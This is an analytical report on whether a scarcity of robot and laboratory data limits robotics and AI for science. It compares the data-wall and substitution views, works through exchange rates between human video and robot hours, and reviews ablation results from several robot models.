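# Signs that a shortage of physical data is, or is not, limiting robotics and AI for science

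## The dispute over data for robots and experimental science

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's controller on examples instead of writing out its rules. In the last few years the field has adopted many of the methods behind large language models. Developers of those models found most of their training data on the internet, where people had put it for other reasons, but there is no comparable stock of robot movements or laboratory measurements. Some researchers expect this shortage to hold back AI in the physical world for a long time. Others think that videos of people, simulation and better learning methods will make up for most of the shortage.

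Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, requires little besides text. Developers split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model until it predicts each next token well. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) puts the training set of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens. The largest robot datasets in the same comparison hold at most about a million episodes, each a full record of one attempt at one task.

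Text also lacks most of what a robot needs. A recipe includes the instruction to crack an egg, but not the angle of the wrist, the force of the grip or the moment when the shell gives way. A robot's controller has to produce movements at that level of detail, many times a second. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that robot data therefore has to combine words, video and the control signals sent to the motors, which YouTube does not offer. He also argued that a sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words, whereas a hand with fingers has about 20 degrees of freedom, and the number of possible motions grows exponentially with each one. That doesn't quite show that robots need enormous amounts of data, since useful motions may be only a small fraction of the possible ones, just as sensible sentences are a small fraction of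 all word strings.

### How a robot learns from examples

In robotics, a *policy* is a trained model that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. It typically takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short run of movements. Policies are usually trained on *demonstrations*, which are recorded performances of a task. In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot directly while the system records its sensors and movements. For *egocentric video*, a person does the task without a robot while wearing a camera, sometimes with equipment that tracks the hands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that the training of one recent model, GR00T N1.7, included 20,000 hours of egocentric video.

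A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy made by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output robot actions. RT-2, the first VLA, output its actions as text tokens. A *world-action model* (WAM) builds on video prediction instead, and learns to predict future frames and actions together. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) justifies this by arguing that a predicted picture of success is useless to a robot without the commands to achieve it. Both designs matter to the dispute because they rely on data that no robot produced.

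*Post-training* is the later, smaller stage that fits a pretrained policy to a particular robot or task. The amount of data it uses varies widely. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 report from the robotics company Generalist AI, describes engineers seeing the benefit of more pretraining after only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. They got their best success rates by using all their data for the tasks, more than 550 hours.

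### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an August 2025 editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would take on the order of 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. He takes the conversion to years from a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and does not show the calculation.

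For text, at least, it is easy to redo. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. With those factors, and 525,960 minutes in a year, Llama 3's training set comes to

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{1.3 \times 300 \times 525{,}960} \approx 73{,}000\ \text{years}$$

of reading day and night. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 220,000 years. So Goldberg's round number is fair as an order of magnitude, and it hardly matters that he counts text and images in the editorial but only text in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), an interview from the following week.

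Goldberg estimates that the largest robot dataset reported so far contains about one year of recordings, which many people and robots working in parallel gathered in less than a year. (Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, used roughly 10,000 hours, or 1.1 years.) By this measure, ChatGPT's dataset is 100,000 times as large. Goldberg calculates that a robot dataset of that size would take 100,000 years to collect at one year of data per calendar year.

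The waiting time is much the weaker of the two numbers because it assumes the pace of collection stays fixed. In November 2025, Generalist AI claimed 270,000 hours of data, about 31 years, and said it was adding 10,000 hours each week. By its next model, GEN-1, it put the total at half a million hours. These are the company's own counts, and they combine data from robots and other collection devices. If those counts are accurate, reaching Goldberg's target would still take about 1,700 years at 10,000 hours a week, but only about eleven if the weekly rate doubled every year.

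Goldberg's figure also treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot motion as equally valuable. He suspects that robots need more data than language models did, since physical skill is more complex. But a VLA starts with a good deal of knowledge from text and images, so it has less left to learn. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The figure also doesn't account for variety, so a year of folding the same towel counts as much as a year spent in a thousand kitchens.

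*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay that answers an earlier version of Goldberg's talk, arrives at a similar gap by another route and then argues it away. The target is 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of the training set for Llama 2. A robot that yields one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second, would need more than 6,000 years of continuous work. Allowing for idle and wasted time, the essay multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. Then come the reductions:

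$$\frac{70{,}000\ \text{robot-years}}{1{,}000\ \text{robots} \times 10\ (\text{simulation}) \times 10\ (\text{human video})} = 0.7\ \text{years}$$

The essay estimates that this would cost around a billion dollars. Spreading the work across a thousand robots mostly requires money, though the robots must also do varied work. The dispute is about the two assumed tenfold savings, without which the same fleet would need 70 years. The essay acknowledges that both are guesses informed by particular experiments, and that the savings may not multiply if the hard part of robotics turns out to be the contact between gripper and object, which only real robots record well.

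### Two views, and a debate that cuts across them

The *data-wall view* is that a shortage of physical data will keep robotics and experimental science well behind language AI until people collect much more. The *substitution view* is that other data (human video, web data, simulation) or more data-efficient learning can make up for most of the shortage.

Goldberg's editorial is a good statement of the first. He grants that simulation works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but argues that manipulation is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and on tiny deformations that engineers can hardly measure, let alone model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem.

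H. Wang of the Chinese robotics company Galbot starts from the same shortage but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Development of intelligent robots in the wave of embodied intelligence*, he guesses that teleoperation can supply millions of pieces of data, while a robust general model may require billions, and concludes that synthetic data will have to make up the difference. Wang has a stake in this view because Galbot has built its models on synthetic data. Goldberg has a stake in his view too, since he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which follows the approach he recommends.

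*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published alongside the editorial, is a written version of a debate among six roboticists. The live debate closed the field's main conference in Atlanta that May, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued the case for data. Rus argued that physics supplies clean models only for controlled settings, and that no set of first principles captures a job like folding laundry. Tedrake said that as his laboratory added demonstrations across many tasks, robots began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program by hand.

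Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, warned of systems that work and then suddenly fail. She saw the open question as how to trade off data against priors, the knowledge a designer builds in. Aude Billard of EPFL said that real-world data is scarce and the variety of tasks endless, so collecting more examples wastes effort unless each adds new information. Frank Park of Seoul National University thought it absurd to keep collecting demonstrations by hand at such expense, and wanted the physics of motion and force built into the models.

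MIT CSAIL presents Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech as an advocate of combining the two approaches, while *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the recording, has him arguing that a long period of empirical work must come before elegant theory. The notes also explain why the accounts differ. The organisers assigned each speaker a side, but the speakers drifted towards their own opinions, which for all six were somewhere in the middle. The debate is therefore a better guide to the available arguments than to the speakers' beliefs.

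It also addressed a different question from the one that separates the data-wall and substitution views. Tedrake's observation shows that more demonstrations help a great deal, which is compatible with the data-wall view, since a shortage does more harm when data is more useful. Park and Kaelbling argued against relying on data, but building in physics reduces the amount needed, so their position is closer to the substitution view. Generalist AI's report has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", which sounds like the substitution view, but the section describes a huge collection effort, which is what the data-wall view calls for.

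### Robots that collect data while they earn

Goldberg's own remedy faces a circular problem. General-purpose robots would generate varied data as they worked, but they don't exist yet because such data is lacking. Existing factory robots run around the clock, but most repeat the same weld or coat of paint, and their owners save little of the data.

Goldberg's solution is to start with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same. Engineers combine learned components with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which uses separate modules for tasks such as planning a movement or filtering a noisy signal, so that each can be tested and repaired on its own. This makes the robot reliable enough for a customer to pay for it. The robot then records data as it works, the data is used to improve its performance, and the company moves on to a similar skill.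 Goldberg calls this a data flywheel. His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's parcel sorters, with human operators who step in when a machine gets stuck. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data (elsewhere Goldberg says 200,000 hours). The company has since extended its robots from sorting to stacking.

Wang doubts that this can work for general robots. Car makers can learn from their customers' driving, he says, but a robotics company cannot ship a half-finished product and wait for users to generate the data. Ambi avoided this problem by choosing a job narrow enough for it to ship a finished product, but its data are narrow as well. Its 22 years of data are twenty times the "largest" dataset in Goldberg's calculation, yet they have not led to a general-purpose robot.

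### Quantity, quality and coverage

Hours of data measure only part of the problem. A shortage of *quantity* means too few recordings of the right kind, and more robots or paid operators will relieve it. A shortage of *quality* means that the recordings omit or blur something the policy needs. YouTube's 35,000 years of video, for example, contain no grip forces. Fixing this requires better sensors or better methods for inferring what the camera missed. A shortage of *coverage* means that the data leave out objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that the policy will meet in use, as with Ambi's parcels.

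There is decent evidence that coverage often matters more than quantity. Kadam and Parsa report that Google's RT-1 learned from about 130,000 episodes, and that when its developers removed parts of the data to see what each contributed, variety mattered more than volume. Generalist AI also found that quality and diversity both mattered more than volume, in the same report in which it declares the data limit gone. A company can therefore collect many times more hours of data and see little improvement in how its robots perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

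### The same question in the laboratory

In experimental science, a data point may be a protein structure that a laboratory has solved or a new material that someone has synthesised and measured. Software can easily propose millions of candidates, but finding out whether one of them folds as predicted, or can be made at all, still takes bench work. The founder of Medra, a company that builds robots to operate ordinary laboratory instruments, told Nautilus that however long one reasons about science, somebody eventually has to run the experiment. Medra's work involves shortages of both robot data and experimental data, since a robot must learn to handle pipettes and tubes before it can add to the supply of measurements.

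Data quality and coverage are also problems in experimental science. Laboratories measure under different conditions. They also seldom publish failed syntheses, so models are trained on far more successes than failures. But the balance between the two views may differ from that in robotics, because physicists can calculate the properties of some molecules and materials quite accurately from known laws. No one can do the same for a hand closing on a wet glass.

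Both views are coherent, and many of the people who state them most firmly have a company to promote. Observations that are more likely under one view than the other are a better guide than these people's statements. Outsiders can check four: the share of non-robot data in robot training, the cost of a usable demonstration, scientific models that improve without new experiments, and results that stall while investment rises.

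## How to tell whether data is the binding constraint

A *binding constraint* is the input on which a given amount of extra spending would improve results most, given the current levels of the other inputs. The idea comes from development economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) urged governments to look for the obstacle whose removal would raise growth most, instead of working through long lists of reforms. That need not be the biggest obstacle. For example, lifting a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do little for growth if firms see nothing worth investing in.

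A robotics developer can spend money on robot data, other data, compute, algorithms (in practice, researchers' salaries) and hardware. Let $P$ be performance, such as the success rate on unfamiliar tasks, $x_i$ the amount of input $i$, and $c_i$ the price of one more unit of it. The return on the next dollar is then

$$\frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}$$

or the gain from one more unit divided by its price. Robot data binds if this number is higher for robot data than for anything else on the list. A company that could buy everything freely would keep moving money to the best return until the returns were about equal. So when one input clearly binds, something is usually slowing its purchase, such as the months it takes to build robots and train operators.

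Data is the binding constraint if spending on data would improve results more than spending the same amount on anything else. If another million dollars would raise the success rate of a company's robots by two points when spent on data, three when spent on better grippers and five when spent on compute, then compute is the binding constraint, even though more data would help. Evidence that more data helps is therefore not enough, because most inputs help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robots generally improved with more data, larger models and more compute. The survey also describes a result from Generalist AI in which models with roughly a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stopped improving as the data grew, while models with seven billion or more kept improving. An engineer who had only the small models might have concluded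 that there was already enough data, without seeing that larger models could benefit from more.

A flat curve is just as easy to misread. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that *π0.5*, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, stopped improving after 25 demonstrations on a low-cost robot arm. But training time didn't grow in proportion to the data, so the model may simply have trained too little, and the experiment that would settle this has not yet been run. In *SiMDex* (2026), the success rate of a baseline policy fell from 50.9% to 40.8% as its robot data grew, but the largest dataset included early, lower-quality teleoperation. A flat curve can also mean that the constraint is coverage rather than quantity. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which extra demonstrations in familiar environments eventually stopped helping, while new environments kept helping.

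### The exchange rate

The *exchange rate*, $e$, is the number of robot hours that one hour of another kind of data replaces, at equal final performance. In the simplest case, performance depends on data only through the sum

$$R + eH$$

where $R$ is hours of robot data and $H$ is hours of human video. Suppose a robot hour costs 100 and a video hour costs 10. A video hour adds $e$ effective hours for 10, so an effective hour from video costs $10/e$. Video therefore pays when $10/e < 100$, which means when $e$ exceeds 0.1. More generally, it pays when $e$ exceeds the price of a video hour divided by the price of a robot hour.

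A budget of 1,000,000 would buy 10,000 robot hours or 100,000 video hours. If each video hour is worth $e$ robot hours, the video is worth 20,000 robot hours when $e$ is 0.2, but only 5,000 when $e$ is 0.05.

Even at $e = 0.2$, which is better than breaking even, video only halves the price of an effective hour, and that does little to close a gap of 100,000 years. The essay that cut 70,000 robot-years to 0.7 assumed a tenfold saving from human video, which would require $e = 1$ at these prices. Video can still matter at a low $e$ if there is enough of it. *HumanScale* (2026) estimates that all public robot data comes to about 20,000 hours, while a single collection of human video includes more than 800,000 egocentric hours. At $e = 0.1$, that collection would be equivalent to 80,000 robot hours, four times the public supply.

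The value of $e$ depends on the unit. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment, EgoMimic, in which two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data beat three hours of robot data. That puts $e$ above 1 per hour. But people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour and the robot only 135, so the same result only shows that $e$ is above about 0.1 per demonstration. A third possible unit is the person-hour of labour. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), a person-hour yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration by teleoperation, which took two people, or about 45 minutes of video recorded by one person alone. The hours counted should also be hours of new data, because *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that repeated data loses value with each pass in robot training.

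Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, made a break-even comparison with real models. They pretrained a WAM on either human or robot recordings, post-trained both versions on the same robot data, and compared success against the cost of the pretraining data. They assumed, rather than measured, that a robot hour costs eight times as much as a human hour, which gives a break-even $e$ of 0.125, and also tried ratios from four to sixteen. On the middle of three test levels, pretraining on the full human dataset led to 72.5% success, compared with 49.0% for the largest robot dataset, which had about twice the assumed cost. Human data would stay ahead even at a ratio of four, where the two datasets would cost about the same.

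### Why the exchange rate can fall

One reason to buy both robot data and video is that a model may learn things from each that it can't learn from the other. Video shows where a hand goes, for instance, but not how hard it grips. $R + eH$ omits this benefit, so it implies that a developer should buy only whichever kind of data gives cheaper effective hours.

Suppose a robot's failure rate, in percent, is

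$$F = \frac{2000}{R + 0.5H} + \frac{1000}{R}$$

The first term covers failures of movement. Both kinds of data reduce these, and an hour of video counts as half an hour of robot data. The second term covers failures of grip force, which only robot data reduces. The marginal exchange rate is the improvement from one more video hour divided by the improvement from one more robot hour. The numbers below are for a company with 100 robot hours.

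| Video hours | Failure rate | Robot hours that the next video hour replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 20.0% | 0.17 |
| 400 | 16.7% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 13.3% | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 0 |

At the earlier prices, more video stops being worth buying after about 370 hours. Comparing results with and without video would not reveal this. Without any video, the company would need 180 robot hours to reach a 16.7% failure rate, so its first 400 video hours replaced 80 robot hours, an *average* exchange rate of 0.2. That is twice the break-even rate, even though the *next* video hour is no longer worth buying.

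Suppose the company now has another 10,000 to spend. Buying 1,000 more hours of video would cut failures from 16.7% to 12.5%, while buying 100 more robot hours would cut them to 10.0%, as low as unlimited video could have taken them without the extra robot hours. The extra robot data also raises the marginal exchange rate back to 0.17, so video is worth buying again. In this model, robot data can be the binding constraint even when most of a company's data is video.

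Robots trained partly in simulation show a similar pattern. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, taught a robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a target. With ten real demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With fifty real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised successes from 10 to 19. In larger tests, a second simulator stood in for the real world. Adding data from the first simulator eventually stopped helping, while adding data from the second raised the level at which performance plateaued. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gains are large, and the plateau appeared in tests with 200 trials per policy.

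Too much simulated data can make a robot perform worse. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), the success rate for picking up and placing a cup fell from 95% to 60% when the simulated share of training rose to 99.5% or more.

The driving results in *SimScale* (2025) are consistent with the grip-force model, although they look like a counterexample. The benefit of simulated data held up as the real data grew tenfold, but the simulated data grew in proportion. In the grip-force model, the marginal exchange rate depends only on the ratio of video to robot hours, so the benefit would have held up there too. Adding more and more simulated data or video while the real data stays fixed would distinguish the two views.

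### Effective data transferred

Researchers at OpenAI had already measured something close to $e$ for language models. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models to predict code in the programming language Python. Some started from scratch, and others had first trained on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, the researchers calculated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict equally well. They called this the *effective data transferred*, $D_T$, and found that it follows

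$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python that the pretrained model trained on, and $N$ is its number of parameters. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the results. $\alpha$ describes how fast the transfer grows with the Python data, $\beta$ describes how fast it grows with model size, and $k$ sets the overall scale. For text to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

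In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on 300,000 characters of Python. Pretraining it on text helped about as much as adding 300 million characters of Python, 1,000 times the original amount. The text collection held 24 billion characters, so on average it took roughly 80 characters of text to match one of Python. Text was still worth using because it cost so little.

The exponents imply that ten times as much Python raises $D_T$ by a factor of only 1.5 ($10^{0.18}$), so the benefit of pretraining relative to the amount of Python data falls to about 15% of what it was. This is a reason for caution about small robot experiments such as *HumanEgo* (2026), where replacing 30 minutes of robot data with 30 minutes of human video raised success from 65% to 95%. The same video might help a company with 100,000 hours of robot data much less. A tenfold larger model raises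 $D_T$ by a factor of 2.4, however, so larger models may get more out of the same video, which would favor the substitution view.

The formula fits only when target data is scarce. When Python data was plentiful, pretraining made small models worse, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They also tested only Python as the target, not robot data.

The formula has no term for the amount of pretraining data, so it can't predict what another million hours of video would add. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, uses a formula that does include it:

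$$L = (A\,p^{-a} + G)\,f^{-b} + E$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error, $p$ the number of pretraining steps and $f$ the amount of target data. $E$ is the error that no amount of data removes, and $A$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $G$ is the *transfer gap*, which corresponds to grip force in the invented example. As pretraining increases, $A\,p^{-a}$ approaches zero but $G$ stays the same, and only more target data can reduce the error $G$ causes.

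Barnett fitted this to 750 training runs of a language model. $G$ ranged from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional world. He speculates that progress in robotics may depend heavily on the transfer gap from cheap data, though he didn't measure that gap. The gap between human video and robot manipulation should be large if the data-wall view is right and small if the substitution view is right.

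### How much a sign should count

Outsiders can rarely run these experiments on a company's models, so they must rely on indirect signs. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, recommends asking what we should expect to see if each explanation is right. The strength of a sign is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing it if data is the binding constraint divided by the probability of seeing it if data is not. Multiplying your prior odds that data is the constraint by this ratio gives your updated odds. A sign with a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however striking it looks.

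Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* lists four signs that a shortage of skilled workers is holding an economy back: skilled workers are expensive, growth responds when their supply changes, firms try to get around the shortage, and industries that need few of them do relatively well. By analogy with the third sign, robotics companies may be turning to human video because a lack of robot data is holding them back. But people who think robot data is the binding constraint and people who don't would both expect companies to try video, so its use is weak evidence for either view. The two groups disagree about how well video will work.

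Signs can also overlap. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between the substitution view and the data-wall view, then learns that the share of human video in robot training has risen and the average cost of a demonstration has fallen. If each change had a 60% chance of happening under the substitution view and a 30% chance under the data-wall view, each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of substitution. Multiplying the ratios as if the signs were independent gives odds of 4 to 1 for substitution, or a probability of 80%.

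But the arrival of a cheap head-mounted camera could explain both. Companies would record more video, and the average cost would fall because video is cheap, even if teleoperation cost as much as ever. Suppose that once the video share has risen, the average cost has a 90% chance of falling under either view. The combined ratio is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9} = 2$$

and the reader should stop at 2 to 1, or 67%. The second sign added nothing. In practice the overlap is usually partial, so the thing to ask about each new sign is how probable it was under each view *given the signs already counted*. Investment can be a common cause as well, since the same money may pay for more video, more teleoperators and more published results.

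### Thresholds and predictions

Thresholds need to be set before anyone looks at the results. Suppose a company reports that 70% of its training hours came from human video. Supporters of the substitution view can cite the 70%, while supporters of the data-wall view can cite the 30% for which the company still paid the price of robot data. Unless they said beforehand what share they expected, neither side has learned much.

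Choosing the measure after seeing the results is just as bad. If five independent measures each have a 20% chance of favouring a view by luck, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. This is easy to do, because "share of non-robot data" can mean a share of hours, of episodes or of the examples drawn during training.

A usable threshold specifies a measure, a level and a date. An example is the prediction that, by the end of 2027, doubling the amount of human video while keeping robot hours fixed will cut failures in unfamiliar homes by at least a quarter. Before the test, supporters of each view can write down how probable they think this is. The ratio of their answers shows how strongly the result would favor one view if the prediction comes true. If both say 50%, the test would not help settle the dispute.

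The table gives the direction of each prediction.

| Sign | What to measure | Data-wall view predicts | Substitution view predicts | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of non-robot data in robot training | Share by hours and by examples drawn, plus the gain from adding non-robot data while robot data stays fixed | The share may rise, but gains fade until developers add robot data | The share rises and gains continue with few new robot hours | Developers use video because it is cheap, even if each hour teaches little |
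| Cost of a usable demonstration | Full cost of each recording that passes quality checks, for tasks of equal difficulty | Developers keep paying high prices for robot demonstrations, especially of contact-heavy tasks | Developers pay less for robot demonstrations, or buy fewer, because cheaper data works as well | Wages, subsidies or lower standards changed the price |
| Scientific models that improve without new experiments | Accuracy on later laboratory results, with the set of training measurements fixed | Accuracy levels off until laboratories supply new measurements | Accuracy keeps rising through better methods, calculation or compute | The test cases closely resemble the training data |
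| Results that stall while investment rises | Success on a fixed set of unfamiliar tasks, alongside spending on each input | Results stall despite more compute and larger models, and recover when new physical data arrives | Results keep improving, or recover without much new physical data | Hardware, too little training or a test that is already nearly solved causes the stall |

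## How much of a robot's training data comes from robots

If human video, web data or simulation can substitute for robot data at a lower price, developers should increasingly use them. The share of non-robot data in robot training is therefore an obvious sign to watch. But published shares are hard to compare, because the same model's training data can appear to be mostly robot data or mostly other data, depending on what one counts.

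### Hours, examples and stages

*UniWAM* (2026), which describes a WAM, lists about 4,958 hours of robot recordings and 5,072 hours of human hands at work. About 1,600 of the robot hours come from InternData-A1, a dataset that *OpenWAM* (2026), a paper on another WAM, classes as synthetic. That leaves physical robots supplying about a third of the total hours.

A source's share of the recorded hours can also differ from its share of the data a model trains on. Developers give each source a *sampling weight*, which sets how often training draws on it. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes keeping only every seventh frame of one large set of robot recordings, while keeping every frame of some smaller and more varied sets. If two sources had equal hours and frame rates, and only one was thinned this way, it would supply an eighth of the training examples instead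 of half.

OpenWAM takes 40% of its training frames from physical robots, 30% from simulated robots and 30% from egocentric video. The video has no robot actions, so it trains only the part of the model that predicts what happens next in the scene. Physical robots supply 57% of the frames that can teach the model how to act, and simulated robots supply the other 43%.

The share of robot data can also change from one training stage to the next. In one published mixture, the share differs with each way of counting. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) added recordings of people doing four tasks, including clearing a table and sorting eggs, to the training data for a model based on π0.5.

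- By hours, the human video is tiny. It comes to 14 hours, while π0.5 learned from about 400 hours on its target robots, according to Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, and from a much larger amount on other robots.
- By sampling weight, it is substantial. In the final training stage, the researchers drew on the human video for each task as often as on the most similar robot task.
- By stage, it is absent from pretraining and appears only at the end.

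Without pretraining, the model's internal representations of human and robot data stayed separate. Human video may therefore work well in the last stage of training partly because an earlier stage included robot data.

Totals like these usually leave out the data a model learned from before robot training. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for instance, describes a model that starts from Qwen3.5-4B, which had already been trained on images and text. The developers then trained the part that produces movements on instructions and actions, without images, before adding the rest of the data. If the totals included the data used to train the starting model, almost any VLA would appear to have learned mainly from the web.

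### Six sources and a border case

"Non-robot data" covers very different things, so it helps to list the sources separately.

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Web images and text | What objects look like and what instructions mean | Movements that a robot could copy |
| Simulation | Robot movements with exact labels, in huge quantities | Accurate friction and deformation |
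| Egocentric video | Skilled human movement in ordinary places | Forces, and a robot's body |
| Hand-held grippers and gloves | Movements of a gripper or hand in real contact with objects | The arm that will have to make those movements |
| Other robots | Real contact, with a record of the robot's commands | The target robot's shape, cameras and strength |
| The target robot | Everything that the robot senses and does | Variety, because every hour ties up a robot |

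Some of these sources are already large. Kadam and Parsa count 38 million video clips in GR-2's training data and 7.2 million simulated trajectories in Qwen-VLA's. They also describe "neural trajectories", which come from a video model rather than a camera or a physics simulator.

Recordings from hand-held grippers and gloves are the hardest to classify. A person holds or wears a device much like a robot's gripper, usually with a camera attached, and does the task directly. *PRIME W0* (2026) counts roughly 10,000 hours as robot demonstration data, but only 60% of them are teleoperation and similar robot recordings. About 3,000 hours come from these hand-held or worn devices and 1,000 from simulation. Generalist AI uses similar wearable devices but says that the pretraining data of its GEN-0 and GEN-1 models contains no robot data, although all of it would count as robot data under *PRIME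 W0*'s rule.

Both labels hide something that matters to the dispute. No robot takes part in these recordings, so a developer can avoid the expense of robots and teleoperators. But nobody can download the recordings from the internet either, because somebody has to perform each task. Generalist has sent thousands of its grippers to people around the world, as The Daily Upside reports in *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?*

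Much egocentric video is also newly recorded. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a startup, Shift, that offered to clean New York apartments for free so that its cleaners could record the work with cameras under the brims of their caps.

A more useful count would therefore separately report robot recordings, new recordings of people, and data that already exists or that a computer can generate. The most important claim in the data-wall view is that developers need to collect a large amount of new physical data. Using new recordings of people doesn't refute that claim, though it can show that robots aren't necessary for collecting the data.

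### What happens when a source is missing

Researchers can measure what a data source contributes with an *ablation*, in which they remove the source, retrain the model and test the robot on unfamiliar tasks. A good ablation uses the same amount of training for both versions. Ideally, it also replaces the removed data with an equal amount of other data, since otherwise a drop in performance might just come from having less data.

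π0.5 is a useful case because its developers removed several sources separately. The model controls two-armed robots on wheels that tidy kitchens and bedrooms. Its 400 hours of recordings from such robots came from about 100 homes and made up just 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of robot training.

The other 97.6% included a lot of data from other robots, such as arms fixed in place in people's homes and various laboratory robots. It also included captions and questions about web images, and labels that divide a job like cleaning a bedroom into steps.

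Black and colleagues tested the versions on four household jobs in mock homes, with ten trials of each job. Removing either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots significantly reduced performance, and removing both reduced it further. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to these jobs, but it made the robot considerably worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from the robot data.

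That understates what the web contributed, because the version "without web data" still started from a vision-language model trained on web data. The experiment only measured the value of adding more. But when GPT-4 chose the robot's next step without being trained on robot data, it performed worst of all the methods compared.

A model trained only on the target robot's own data, from all 104 locations, did much worse than one that also used the other sources. Even a model trained on recordings from the test homes did much worse without those sources. When all the sources were used, the model trained on 104 other locations performed about as well as one that had trained in the test homes.

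Data from the target robot is far from the only useful kind, but most of the demonstrated replacement came from other robots. That is encouraging for a company that wants to reuse old recordings on a new machine, but it gives little support to the substitution view, which requires the replacement to come from sources other than robots. None of these ablations removed all 400 hours of data from the target robots, so they don't show whether a smaller amount would have been enough.

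*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the robotics company AgiBot, also looks like strong evidence of transfer between robots. Its developers expanded one stage of training from 300 to 30,000 hours and tested the model on 100 tasks with unfamiliar scenes and objects. The success rate on one robot, the G2-90D, rose from 13.4% to 31.1%, although less than 2% of the data came from that robot.

But the smaller datasets had roughly the same proportions as the largest one, so the G2-90D's own data also grew about a hundredfold. Some of the 17.7-point gain may have come from that growth. The model was also generally better at skills with more training data. It failed to work a zip in all 240 trials, and the dataset included only 16.4 hours of zip data.

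### Half a million hours without a robot

Generalist AI's GEN-1, released in April 2026, shows how little data from the target robot might be necessary. The company says it used about one hour of robot data for each task, after pretraining on more than 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices. Robot data therefore made up about one part in 500,000 of the training hours for any one task. That hour is still important because it is the model's first exposure to both the task and the robot's body.

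The company's results include what amounts to an ablation of the non-robot data:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The average success rate rises from 19% in the first column to 64% in the second, which is the best evidence here that data from people can help robots. The jump to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had more pretraining data but also better training methods, some learning by trial and error, and human guidance.

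These figures come from the company that makes the product, and it is not entirely clear what the data included. The GEN-0 report attributed the data to a network of "data collection devices and robots", while the later announcement says that pretraining for both models used no robot data. Both statements could be true if the robots' recordings were used only in post-training, but neither document says whether they were.

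The next model, GEN-1.5, may need even less. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese article from August 2026, reports that a person can demonstrate a task once with a pair of simple grippers, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot will attempt it without changing the model's parameters. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. That seems right, since nobody could learn to grasp and control objects from a few seconds of demonstration. The skill has to come from Generalist's pretraining data, which took a very large effort to collect.

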